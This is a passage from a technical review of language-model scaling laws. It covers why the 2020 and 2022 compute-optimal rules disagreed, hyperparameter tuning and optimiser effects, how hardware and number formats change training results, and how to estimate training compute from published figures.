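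The mistake wasted a lot of compute. GPT-3 and PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, were trained on only about 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter, respectively. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the newer rule cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 at GPT-2's scale and by a factor of 4 at PaLM's.

### Moving one law to the other

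Porian and colleagues started from a close copy of the 2020 setup and made corrections one by one. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two text collections. At each of 12 compute budgets, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted *a* to those sizes.

| Setup | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter (RefinedWeb) |
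|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay added | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The largest change came from counting a language model's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The 2020 team left this layer out of both N and C, which excluded roughly 10% of the compute of the larger models and 90% of the compute of the smallest. This understates the size of the best model by a lot for small budgets but only slightly for large ones, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it really does.

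Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. The 2020 team used the same warm-up for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. For small budgets, the best number of training tokens was close to or below that, so these models needed extra text to get past the warm-up. This again made the best model size for small budgets come out too small. Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters, which lowered the exponent a by another 0.10.

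Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate schedule, because the 2020 team did not match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. Correcting this moved a by only 0.03. The last correction tuned the learning rate, batch size and one optimiser setting separately for each model size. The 2020 setup used fixed batches of 524,288 tokens, so the best small models made only a few hundred updates. The tuned runs had no decay, so the fair comparison is with the warm-up row. Relative to that row, a fell by 0.09 on one dataset and 0.11 on the other. At Chinchilla's budget, the final rule predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

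In a series like this, each cause's share can depend on the order of the changes. One further experiment partly checks this by combining the tuned settings with the old counting and the old warm-up. It gave an a of 0.717 on RefinedWeb, close to the adjusted 0.73. Tuning first lowers a by 0.12, about the same as tuning last, so its effect hardly depends on the order. The experiment does not separate the effects of counting and warm-up.

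Comparing only the losses would have hidden the problem, because the two errors nearly cancelled. The long warm-up and large batches raised the small models' losses, but leaving the last layer out of the compute count made their compute look smaller. As a result, the faulty setup's curve of best loss against compute almost coincides with the corrected one.

### Where the two explanations differ

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to counting, using only published numbers. The 2020 team excluded all embedding parameters, which link the tokens of the vocabulary to the network's internal representation. If M is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, the sizes of the Chinchilla models follow

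total parameters ≈ M + 47,491·M^(1/3)

At M = 1 million, the embeddings make up 83% of the total. At 10 million they are about half, and at 1 billion less than 5%.

Pearce and Song put this relation into the loss formula of Hoffmann et al. and worked out how the best M grows with compute, leaving out the embeddings' compute too. The exponent changes with M, so the result is not a power law. With the corrected constants, their equation gives an exponent of 0.85 at M = 10 million, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at 1 billion, and it approaches 0.51 for very large models. They then simulated 20 models across the size range of the 2020 study and fitted a single power law, as the 2020 team had done. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. In real runs with five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted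 and 0.74 without the embeddings.

Both groups see counting as the largest cause, but they disagree about warm-up. Pearce and Song reach 0.73 without it, while Porian and colleagues needed both the long warm-up and the old counting to get 0.717. One reason is that the two groups tried to explain different numbers. The adjusted exponent already includes a correction for batch size, so there is less to explain than with the direct fit of 0.88. But if counting alone produced 0.74 or more, the long warm-up should have raised the adjusted exponent further.

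The training runs are better evidence on this point than the simulation, which assumes that the formula holds for models with as few as 790 parameters, although the smallest models it was based on had tens of millions. Porian and colleagues' runs used roughly as much compute as the 2020 study, about a thousand times as much as the five small models. The simulation does explain why a team that leaves out the embeddings will find a different exponent in each size range.

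### The faulty fit of 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their rule in three ways. Two of them looked for the best size directly, and the third fitted the loss formula and derived the best size from it. The fitted formula gave a = 0.454 and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team trained Chinchilla at 20. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got a = 0.513 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

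The published confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, should have raised suspicion. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would need about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. The interval was too narrow because the fitting program stopped early, which also made the constants wrong. The program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the resulting numbers were so small that the search ended almost at once. This happened in every repeat of the fit, so the repeats barely differed.

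The advice to scale model size and data together has held up, as has the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants are less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which the formula fits badly. Including those runs raises B from 2,085 to 12,530 and β from 0.37 to 0.45, but a stays at 0.51 and the best ratio rises only to about 26. The team also had to read the losses from the colours of a published figure, which limits the precision to about 0.01. Agreement between the three methods doesn't prove the results correct either, since *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in the most widely used one.

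### How much tuning a small model needs

Hyperparameters are the settings a team chooses before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that poor hyperparameter choices explain why many researchers found no reliable scaling laws in small models. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, then used models of 67 to 134 million for validation and models of 268 million for testing. At each scale, they tried many randomly chosen configurations and kept the best.

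No law was visible with 4 configurations per scale, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256. Most teams try far fewer configurations.

Small models need more tuning because fewer of their configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, four random tries have a 28% chance of including a good configuration for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The small model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. A team that tries the same small number of configurations at every size therefore tunes its small models less well, which exaggerates the benefit of scale.

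Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of which parameters to count makes little difference, and that decaying the learning rate cuts the test error by 98%. Both results seem to contradict the 2024 reconstructions, but they concern a different quantity, and a factor can affect one quantity much more than another. Lourie and colleagues measured how well a law predicts loss, and all six ways of counting parameters gave reasonable laws. The reconstructions measured how a team should divide its compute, which depends heavily on what N includes. Decay lowers the loss considerably but doesn't change the best division much.

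Tuning doesn't remove the limits on extrapolation. Laws that Lourie and colleagues fitted to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the floor E varied so much. Uncertainty in E also affected their comparison of two transformer designs, which differ in where they rescale the network's internal signals. One design, pre-norm, did better at every size they trained. The fitted laws predicted that the other design would eventually overtake it if each had its own E, but not if they shared one. A difference between two laws isn't yet established if it depends on E in this way.

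Hundreds of training runs at full scale would be too expensive, so teams have to choose settings using small models. A team can write the model's equations so that the best settings stay roughly constant across sizes, or it can fit power laws to the best settings and extrapolate. Porian and colleagues fitted power laws. Their predicted batch sizes were within 60% of those from a similar rule by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but their learning rates differed by a factor of two to three, which shows that such rules do not transfer perfectly between teams. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) advises against spending the whole tuning budget on the smallest models, because they give a poor estimate of the trend's slope, and a small error in the slope leads to a large error in the settings predicted for full scale.

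### Optimisers and data

Some differences between laws remain after careful tuning, including those due to the optimiser, the procedure that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. For years nearly everyone used AdamW, but several developers have adopted the newer Muon. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) collects conflicting reports of Muon's advantage. One study found a 1.4-fold saving in compute, another that Muon matches AdamW with 52% of the compute, and a third that the advantage shrinks to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters.

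If Muon changes only the constants of the law, its advantage in compute stays roughly the same at every scale. If it changes the exponents, the advantage grows or shrinks with scale, and a law fitted with AdamW will mislead a team that uses Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted a separate law for each:

AdamW: L = 1.7324 + 21.43/N^0.1555 + 276.4/D^0.2804

Muon: L = 1.8063 + 32.75/N^0.1864 + 59.02/D^0.2074

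At 20 tokens per parameter and 1.2 billion parameters, these laws predict a loss 0.016 lower for Muon than for AdamW, which is equivalent to about 15% of compute. At 7 billion parameters, they predict a lower loss for AdamW (2.571) than for Muon (2.573), and the paper reports this reversal as a prediction. But the fits don't establish the reversal, because the gap of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit on its own data (0.003 and 0.005).

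*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) estimates the exponents once, usually with AdamW, and then fits only a few scaling factors for each other optimiser. This gave tighter and more stable fits for five optimisers on two architectures and two datasets. Because the method assumes that all optimisers share the same exponents, it cannot by itself show whether Muon changes them.

The effect of data is just as hard to isolate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found the best ratio to be 10 to 12 tokens per parameter instead of 20, which means a model about a third larger for a fixed compute budget. The ratio was similar for two pools of text and for every method of selecting from them, so the difference from 20 may have more to do with how the team trained or counted than with better data. DeepSeek estimated the exponent *a* at 0.578 on OpenWebText2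 and credited the quality of that text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs repeated some of the data.

Data can still affect the fitted law. In models that classify particle jets, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that changing the pretraining data shifted the best split of compute from an even one between model size and data to one that strongly favours data. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a parameter for data quality to the loss formula, so cleaner text counts for more. Another developer could use such a law only after measuring the quality of its own data in the same way.

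### Predicting from the whole configuration

In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) feed the full list of settings to a predictor instead of adding one term per factor. The inputs include N, D, the network's shape, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and a label for the project that ran the training. They first fitted the formula of Hoffmann et al. to the best run at each combination of N and D, then trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to predict how far each run's loss is from the formula's prediction.

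The training data were 3,225 runs of models with fewer than 430 million parameters, from two open projects. One is the optimiser study behind the two laws above, and the other, StepLaw, varied only the learning rate and batch size at each scale. The test runs used larger models, up to about 1.2 billion parameters, and up to ten times the compute. The average errors in loss were:

| Method | Optimiser study | StepLaw |
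|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.0168 | 0.0223 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.0325 | 0.0246 |
| Formula of Hoffmann et al. | 0.0240 | 0.0440 |
| Same formula, fitted per optimiser | 0.0211 | not applicable |

The formula is at a disadvantage here because it gives one prediction for each N and D, and many of the test runs had deliberately poor settings. Fitting a separate law for each optimiser alone closes over a third of the gap on the optimiser study. The decision trees did worse there than the plain formula, although they had beaten it easily on small models, so having all the settings as inputs evidently does not guarantee good extrapolation. The formula's error was lower on the larger models than on the small ones, which fits the finding by Lourie and colleagues that settings matter less as models grow.

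The project label is the main weakness in predictions across developers. It stands for everything the other inputs leave out, such as the data recipe, and the predictor was not trained on a new developer's label. Zhang and colleagues held out larger models but not a whole project, which would have been hard with only two projects. They do not expect the method to work for an unfamiliar dataset or architecture without further training on runs from it. Their data contain no mixture-of-experts models.

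### Comparing two teams' laws

The first step in explaining a disagreement is to refit the other team's law from its own data, but this is often impossible. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Of these, 40 describe the training setup, 36 define the variables in their equations and 28 explain how they fitted the curve. Only 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide scores or model checkpoints. Fifteen do not say how they counted parameters or compute, the choice that moved the 2020 exponent most. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists five sets of language-model runs that others can refit, including those of Porian and colleagues, but the original Chinchilla measurements are still not public.

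The refit should use the original procedure before any improved one. For the formula of Hoffmann et al., *Ambiguous Fits* describes a grid of starting values that amounts to 4,500 separate searches. It also reports that researchers commonly average the errors and leave the search at its default settings, a combination that can end a search too early. Multiplying the averaged error by a large number and running the fit again is a simple way to check for this. The best constants should not change, so if they do, the first search had not finished. Kricheli and colleagues found a related failure in 183 of their 900 fits of the 2020 team's loss formula, where the search left two of the four constants at their starting values.

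If the refit recovers the published law, the next step is to convert both teams' data to the same definitions. N and C should include the same layers, and losses should be measured on the same text in the same unit, because loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Both datasets also need the same formula. The 2020 loss formula has no floor E and combines the effects of N and D differently from the 2022 formula. *Skaling* (2026) tests a hybrid that keeps the 2020 combination but takes its exponents from the 2022 formula. When fitted to a full grid of runs, the hybrid and the 2022 formula had similar errors far outside the data, 2.3 and 2.5 in the paper's units. When fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the hybrid had an error of 1.6 and the 2022 formula 9.8. Two teams could therefore disagree because one chose a formula that its runs could not fit reliably, or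 because its runs covered too narrow a range of tokens per parameter.

Training new models is worthwhile only after these steps. The team rebuilds the other team's setup in its own code and confirms that it reproduces that team's exponent. It then changes one remaining factor at a time, such as architecture, data, optimiser or numerical precision, and retunes after each change. It should also start from the setup with all the changes made and undo individual changes, to see whether their effects depend on the order.

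This takes little compute at small scale. Each constant-learning-rate experiment by Porian and colleagues took 1.54×10^20 FLOP, less than half the compute of the largest single run in Delphi's fit. Their tuning took another 2.04×10^20 FLOP, although they estimate that a sweep of small models using 1.44×10^19 FLOP would have led to similar settings. A smooth loss trend that predicts a larger run is a good sign that the tuning is sufficient. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, only the fully tuned setup produced a trend that extrapolated well, and the loss of a new model trained with about three times the compute of the largest earlier runs fell on that trend.

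The result should include an interval for a and the recommended model size at the target budget, because a small difference in a can matter a little or a lot depending on how far the fit is extrapolated. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. If two teams' recommendations for such a run both fall within that range, the teams may not really disagree.

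## Repeating a training run on different hardware

Marin switched from Google's chips to Nvidia's before the largest run in its series. The loss formula uses only model size (N) and the number of training tokens (D), so for a given N and D it predicts the same loss on any hardware.

A test has to separate two effects of hardware. A machine's arithmetic, its software or the settings a team chooses to suit it can change the trained model. The machine can also change the speed, energy use and price of training. These don't change the loss at a given N and D, but they affect how large N and D can be within a given budget.

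### How hardware can change a trained model

Computers use a limited number of binary digits to store each value, and developers choose formats that their chips process quickly. FP32, or single precision, keeps 24 significant binary digits, while BF16, a common format for training language models, keeps 8. FP8 and FP4 have only eight and four binary digits in total, including the sign and exponent. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of FP4 called MXFP4, in which a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, a power of two that adjusts their range. Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350X can multiply MXFP4 numbers directly, so moving a training run to new hardware may also change its number format. Earlier work cited in *CertiSum* came close to the quality of BF16 with the right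 training recipe, but even a small shortfall could change a scaling law's constants.

Even with the format fixed, the order in which a machine adds numbers affects the result. BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Training consists largely of sums with thousands of terms, but chips usually keep the running total in a wider format, which makes the rounding errors much smaller.

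The order in which numbers are added depends on how a team splits the training examples, weight matrices or long texts among its chips. Each chip adds up its own share before the machine combines the partial sums, so using a different number of chips changes the order. Within a chip, the software chooses among several programs for the same operation, sometimes by timing them, and these programs also add in different orders. The MXFP4 standard leaves the rounding of the running total to the manufacturer, so two vendors' chips can both comply and still give different results.

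Rhyner and colleagues measured the effect of splitting an 8-billion-parameter model across four chips instead of two, with everything else the same. The model's choice of next token changed in 18 times as many places under MXFP4 as under BF16.

Compilers, which translate a program into instructions for a particular kind of chip, also introduce differences. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) gives an example from JAX, a machine-learning library. If a program multiplies FP32 matrices without specifying a precision, Google's TPUs keep 8 significant binary digits by default, Nvidia's GPUs keep 11 and ordinary processors keep all 24.

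Updating a chip's driver, the software through which programs control it, can change the results of a training run even when the hardware stays the same. Kricheli and colleagues could reproduce their runs bit for bit under one version of Nvidia's driver, but after an update the loss drifted by on the order of 0.001. In the illustrative case used earlier, with a reducible loss of 0.4 and γ of 0.15, a shift of 0.001 is equivalent to about 2% of compute. It is also half the gap between AdamW and Muon that their fitted laws predict at 7 billion parameters. If a team trained its small models first and updated the driver before training the larger ones, the drift would look like an effect of model size.

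Their main finding, that freely varied ratios of tokens to parameters give better forecasts, also held under a larger change, in number format. On Wikipedia text, designs with varied ratios forecast better in 98.7% of comparisons when the models trained entirely in BF16 and 99.7% in FP32, although the BF16 test lacked some of the held-out runs. A conclusion about experimental design can hold across number formats even if the losses change.

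Hardware also affects the loss less directly, through batch size. A machine's memory and number of chips determine which batch sizes run efficiently, so a team that changes machines often changes its batch size too. The team can hold the batch size fixed to measure the effect of the chips alone, or tune its settings for each machine to measure the full effect of changing machines. These comparisons can give different answers, so the team has to choose one before it starts.

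All these differences arise on machines that work as designed, but a faulty chip can also return a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The wrong number may have no lasting effect or may disrupt training, and the loss curve alone does not reveal the cause. Engineers can look for such faults by repeating some steps on another chip of the same type, using software that always adds in the same order so that healthy chips agree exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found exact agreement when running a finished model. Two versions of Nvidia's A100 produced identical internal values, as did two versions of the H100, but the A100's values differed from the H100's.

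Faults that stop the machine are easier to notice. *OPT* (2022) describes how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 A100s. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Restarting from a saved checkpoint need not change the outcome, but the team also lowered the learning rate several times after the loss diverged, which does change the run. These changes may partly explain why scaling laws fitted to smaller OPT models predicted this one so badly.

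Small arithmetic differences tend to grow, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) compared two separately written programs for training the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Given the same weights and the same batch, their losses differed by 0.000007. After ten steps, the difference was 0.00013, or 18 times as large. This is still tiny, but ten steps are too few to show where the growth would stop.

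Two runs can end with quite different weights and still reach the same loss, as they do when only the seed changes. Finished models behave similarly. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports that two Nvidia GPUs running the same model gave different outputs in about 58% of calls, while accuracy differed by at most 0.010. For a scaling law, it matters most whether losses are systematically higher on one machine than on another.

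### What a budget buys

In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), the same small training run reached essentially identical final validation losses on Nvidia's T4 and A10. The A10 was about 8 times as fast and cost 1.7 times as much per hour, so each training token was 4.7 times cheaper.

A law that predicts loss from model size (N) and training data (D) would hold on both GPUs, but one based on money spent would not, because the A10 provides 4.7 times as much compute for the same price. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, that increase lowers the reducible loss by about a quarter if the team divides the compute well between model size and data. Another developer can therefore use a published curve of loss against cost or training time only after correcting for the price and speed of its own machines.

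Predicting energy use takes a separate law. Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, measured how much energy GPUs used to generate images with finished models. Leaving aside the terms for number format and image resolution, their law is

energy ∝ FLOP^α × g

where g is a factor for the type of GPU, set to 1 for the A100. On the A100, α was between 0.97 and 0.99 for three image models, so energy use was almost proportional to compute. For the A6000, a workstation GPU, the fitted g was 1.57 with the Flux model and 1.36 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The same work thus took 57% more energy than on the A100 in one case and 36% more in the other. The two fits used different generation settings, which may explain part of the gap between them.

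The paper describes fitting the law to A100 data and using it to predict results on the A6000. Holding out a whole GPU type is the right way to test a claim about new hardware, because holding out random measurements would leave every GPU type in the fitting data and test only interpolation. However, the published A6000 results use data from both GPUs and include a fitted g for the A6000, so it is unclear whether they come from a true hold-out.

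The law also provides no value of g for a GPU that wasn't in the data used to fit it. A law fitted only to the A100 would use g = 1 for the A6000. If the factors above are right, it would underestimate energy by 36% for Flux and 27% for Stable Diffusion. The correlation between predicted and measured energy could still be nearly perfect, because multiplying every prediction by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. Hold-out results therefore have to include the size of the errors as well as a correlation.

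The project label in Zhang and colleagues' predictor has the same weakness. A law for unseen hardware would need to replace such a label with a specification buyers can look up, such as peak speed or memory bandwidth. Iyengar and colleagues avoided continuous measures because using them might overfit the available data. That worry is reasonable with only three types of GPU, and measuring more types would address it.

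### Direct comparisons of training runs

*OLMo* (2024) reports the best-known early comparison. The OLMo team trained on two clusters to check that its code worked equally well on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. One run used up to 256 machines with four AMD MI250X GPUs each, and the other used 27 machines with eight Nvidia A100s each. By 2 trillion tokens, the two runs had nearly identical results on the team's benchmarks. Because the team also chose slightly different batch sizes to make each cluster run faster, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chips. It does show that switching clusters and batch sizes together did little harm.

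*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared an A100 with Cerebras's CS-2, a machine built around one very large chip. Each machine trained one model with 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. The A100's model scored higher on all eight benchmarks, by between 0.03% and 0.39% in relative terms. One model per machine is not enough to tell whether this small advantage is real, because one lucky seed could raise a model's scores on all eight. The chance of one model leading on every benchmark would be less than 1% if the machines were equally good and the benchmarks were independent, but the benchmarks are not independent.

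*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) split single training runs between the two brands. For models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the loss curves closely overlapped those from all-AMD and all-Nvidia clusters. This is good evidence that the mixed system has no large errors, but much weaker evidence about a scaling law, because the curves cover only 500 steps and could differ by a few thousandths without it showing on a plot.

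Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, came closer to a like-for-like test. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens using an accelerator whose maker they do not name, then repeated the run on A100s with the same code, settings and order of training data. The average score on 12 benchmarks was 0.4820 on the first accelerator and 0.4821 on the A100s, but the validation loss was 0.015 lower on the first.

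The match in average benchmark scores is partly luck. Across three seeds on the first machine, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.0021, so two runs there would typically differ by about 0.003. Scores on individual benchmarks differed between the machines by as much as 0.029, but some were higher on the first machine and others on the second, and the differences happened to cancel in the average.

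The gap in loss matters more for a scaling law. Other figures in the paper imply a total loss of about 2.5, so 0.015 is about 0.6% of it, or three times the error of Delphi's best forecast. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model of this size trained on this much data has a reducible loss of 0.67, so the gap corresponds to a difference of about 13% in compute. This conversion is rough because Zhao and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer.

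The comparison includes only one run on each machine, so we can't tell whether the hardware caused the gap. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports run-to-run variation in loss of roughly 0.35% for models with 111 to 590 million parameters. If this is a standard deviation and also applies to the larger model, two runs on the same machine would typically differ by about 0.5%, which is close to the observed gap. The two runs may also have differed in architecture. Zhao and colleagues list 32 attention heads in their main description of the model and 16 in their description of the A100 run, though this could be an error in the text.

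Software can remove the arithmetic differences altogether, but this takes extra computation. MXFP4 numbers are so coarse that, within a given sum, every product is a whole multiple of the same small unit. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 2^24, about 16.8 million, exactly. If the absolute values of all the products in a sum add up to fewer than 2^24 units, no partial sum needs rounding, and every order of addition gives the same answer. Rhyner and colleagues found that 99.2% of the matrix results in their training runs needed no more than 24 binary digits. Their software uses the chip's fast arithmetic where it can confirm with little computation that the result will be exact, and slower exact routines elsewhere.

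In a 200-step test on an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary MXFP4 training produced different losses on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200 from the first step, while the exact-arithmetic method produced identical weights on both. On the MI350X, the exact method made each training step take 12% to 61% longer at the larger input sizes measured. Exact arithmetic would make hardware tests much easier to interpret, because any remaining difference between two machines with the same settings would point to a fault.

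### A design that separates the causes

None of these comparisons repeats a full training run several times on both machines, so none can separate the effect of the platform from ordinary variation. Pazienza's study of AlphaFold 3 shows how to separate the two. AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. For each input and seed, it generates five candidate structures and ranks them. The study's design also applies to training, although its percentages do not, because it only runs the finished model.

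Pazienza kept the inputs, weights and settings the same and compared three kinds of change: recompiling the program on the same machine, moving to a different machine, and using a new seed. He registered the plan after a small pilot and before the main runs. The core of the study used 60 proteins, each with a bound molecule, and five seeds, which gave 300 predictions on each of two TPU generations (v5e and v6e) and on Nvidia's L4 GPU.

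| Change | Different structure ranked first | Top structure switched between correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiled on either TPU | 0% | 0% |
| Recompiled on the L4 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| TPU v6e to L4 | 20.7% | 3.3% |
| New seed on the TPU v6e | not comparable | 9.7% |

Moving from the TPU to the L4 changes the top structure in 20.7% of predictions (fourth row), but recompiling on the L4 alone changes it in 7.3%. The move itself therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.7 to 18.0. Changing the seed switches the top structure between correct and incorrect almost three times as often as changing the machine does.

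Pazienza also looked for settings that would make the machines agree. Raising the precision of matrix multiplication on both the v6e and the L4 did not change the disagreement rate, which stayed at 20.7% of predictions. Running the main part of the network in FP32 instead of BF16 only lowered it to 20.0%. Making both changes lowered it to 0.3%. A team that tried one change at a time would have concluded that neither precision setting mattered, so the advice to start with all the changes and then undo them one by one applies to hardware too.

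With both changes, the upper end of the interval for disagreement was below 5%, the limit set in advance, for all ten pairs of the five accelerators. The predictions took about 50% longer and were no more accurate. The share of correct top structures was 70.7% on every accelerator. Before the changes, it had ranged only from 70.0% to 71.0%, even though many individual predictions differed between accelerators.

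A training study could copy this design with small models. The team would repeat a run on the same machine with the same seed, then rebuild the software, then change the seed, and finally move to the other machine. It would record the chip, driver, compiler version, number format and division of work for every run. If the loss varies as much after a rebuild as after a move, the chips probably aren't causing the variation.

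### Showing that two platforms agree

A team that moves to new hardware usually hopes to find no difference, and the common mistake is to conclude that the machines agree because a test found no significant difference. A test with few or noisy runs will usually find none, whether or not one exists. In Pazienza's results, for example, two seeds at the highest matrix precision were too few to distinguish switches between correct and incorrect structures on the v6e and the L4 from the effect of recompiling, so the preregistered rule attributed those switches to the default precision setting. With five seeds, the same rule attributed them to the platform.

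An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the two machines agree. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it will ignore, and claims agreement only if the data rule out a larger one. In an invented example, a team sets a margin of 0.004 in loss, then trains five pairs of models with the same N, D and settings, one of each pair on the old machine and one on the new. Each pair has its own seed. The losses have a standard deviation of 0.002 on each machine, and the new machine's losses are higher by 0.001 on average.

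If the random variation on the two machines is independent, the standard error of the mean difference is

√(0.002² + 0.002²)/√5 = 0.00126

For a 90% interval with five pairs, the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.132. The interval extends 2.132 × 0.00126 = 0.0027 on either side of 0.001, from about −0.0017 to 0.0037. It lies between −0.004 and 0.004, so the team can claim equivalence within its margin.

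The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the claim has two parts, that the difference is below 0.004 and that it is above −0.004. Testing each part at the 5% level leaves 5% outside the interval at each end. In practice, the team should calculate the standard deviation from the five differences. If a shared seed and data order make the two losses in a pair rise and fall together, the differences will vary less and the interval will be narrower.

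With the same average difference and the same spread, the conclusion depends on how many pairs the team trains:

| Pairs | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference at the 5% level? | Equivalent within 0.004? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.0116 to 0.0136 | No | No |
| 3 | −0.0038 to 0.0058 | No | No |
| 5 | −0.0017 to 0.0037 | No | Yes |
| 10 | −0.0006 to 0.0026 | No | Yes |
| 40 | 0.0002 to 0.0018 | Yes | Yes |

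With two pairs, the ordinary test shows no significant difference, yet the true gap could be three times the margin. The difference becomes significant with 40 pairs, but it is small enough that the machines are still equivalent for the team's purposes. Five pairs is close to the minimum here, because even if the machines were identical, a test with five pairs and this much seed variation would fail to show equivalence about a third of the time.

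The team must set the margin in advance and, as with the tolerance for a forecast, should base it on the decision that depends on it. In the illustrative case, a margin of 0.004 corresponds to about 7% of compute. Zhao and colleagues' gap of 0.015 is almost four times this margin, but a single pair gives no interval.

Results that are equivalent across hardware for small models may not be equivalent for larger ones. At Chinchilla's size, where less reducible loss remains, a loss gap of 0.004 corresponds to about 15% of compute, compared with 7% for the small models. A margin that is tight enough for the small models can therefore be too loose for the large run.

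Scaling up a training run also changes its arithmetic. A wider network computes longer sums, which allow more rounding error, and a larger model usually needs more chips, which changes how the work is divided. A longer run gives small differences more steps to grow and hardware more time to fail.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, one modified architecture beat the standard one at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion its training broke down with all three seeds. They attribute the breakdown to the architecture and cite the A100 repeat as evidence that the hardware was not responsible. But the repeat covered only the standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about a failure in a different architecture at more than twice the size.

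Training pairs of runs at three or more sizes is therefore better, because it shows whether the difference in loss changes with scale. If the difference stays the same, the new machine has probably shifted the floor E, and the old law needs only a small correction. If it grows or shrinks, the size or data term may have changed, and the team needs a new fit before it extrapolates. Repeated pairs at full size are too expensive, but the team can train briefly on both machines from the same checkpoint of the large model. That would reveal a large numerical error, though it could miss a slow drift.

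## Putting compute and scores from different developers on one scale

A team that tests a scaling law on its own runs knows exactly how it trained them. To test the law on other developers' models, the team has to estimate training compute from what those developers published, and it needs scores measured in the same way for every model. An error in the compute estimate or the scores can make the law's predictions look more or less accurate than they are.

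### Two ways to estimate training compute

If a developer discloses N and D, the formula C = 6ND gives an estimate directly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 = 3.8×10^25 FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a more detailed count for Llama of 4.06×10^25 FLOP, about 7% higher than the simple formula gives. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. This omission is small for Llama because most of its training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but a model trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed count. Some developers publish one themselves. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open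 70-billion-parameter model, includes a script that counts the operations for texts of 4,096 tokens and gives a total of 6.74×10^24 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

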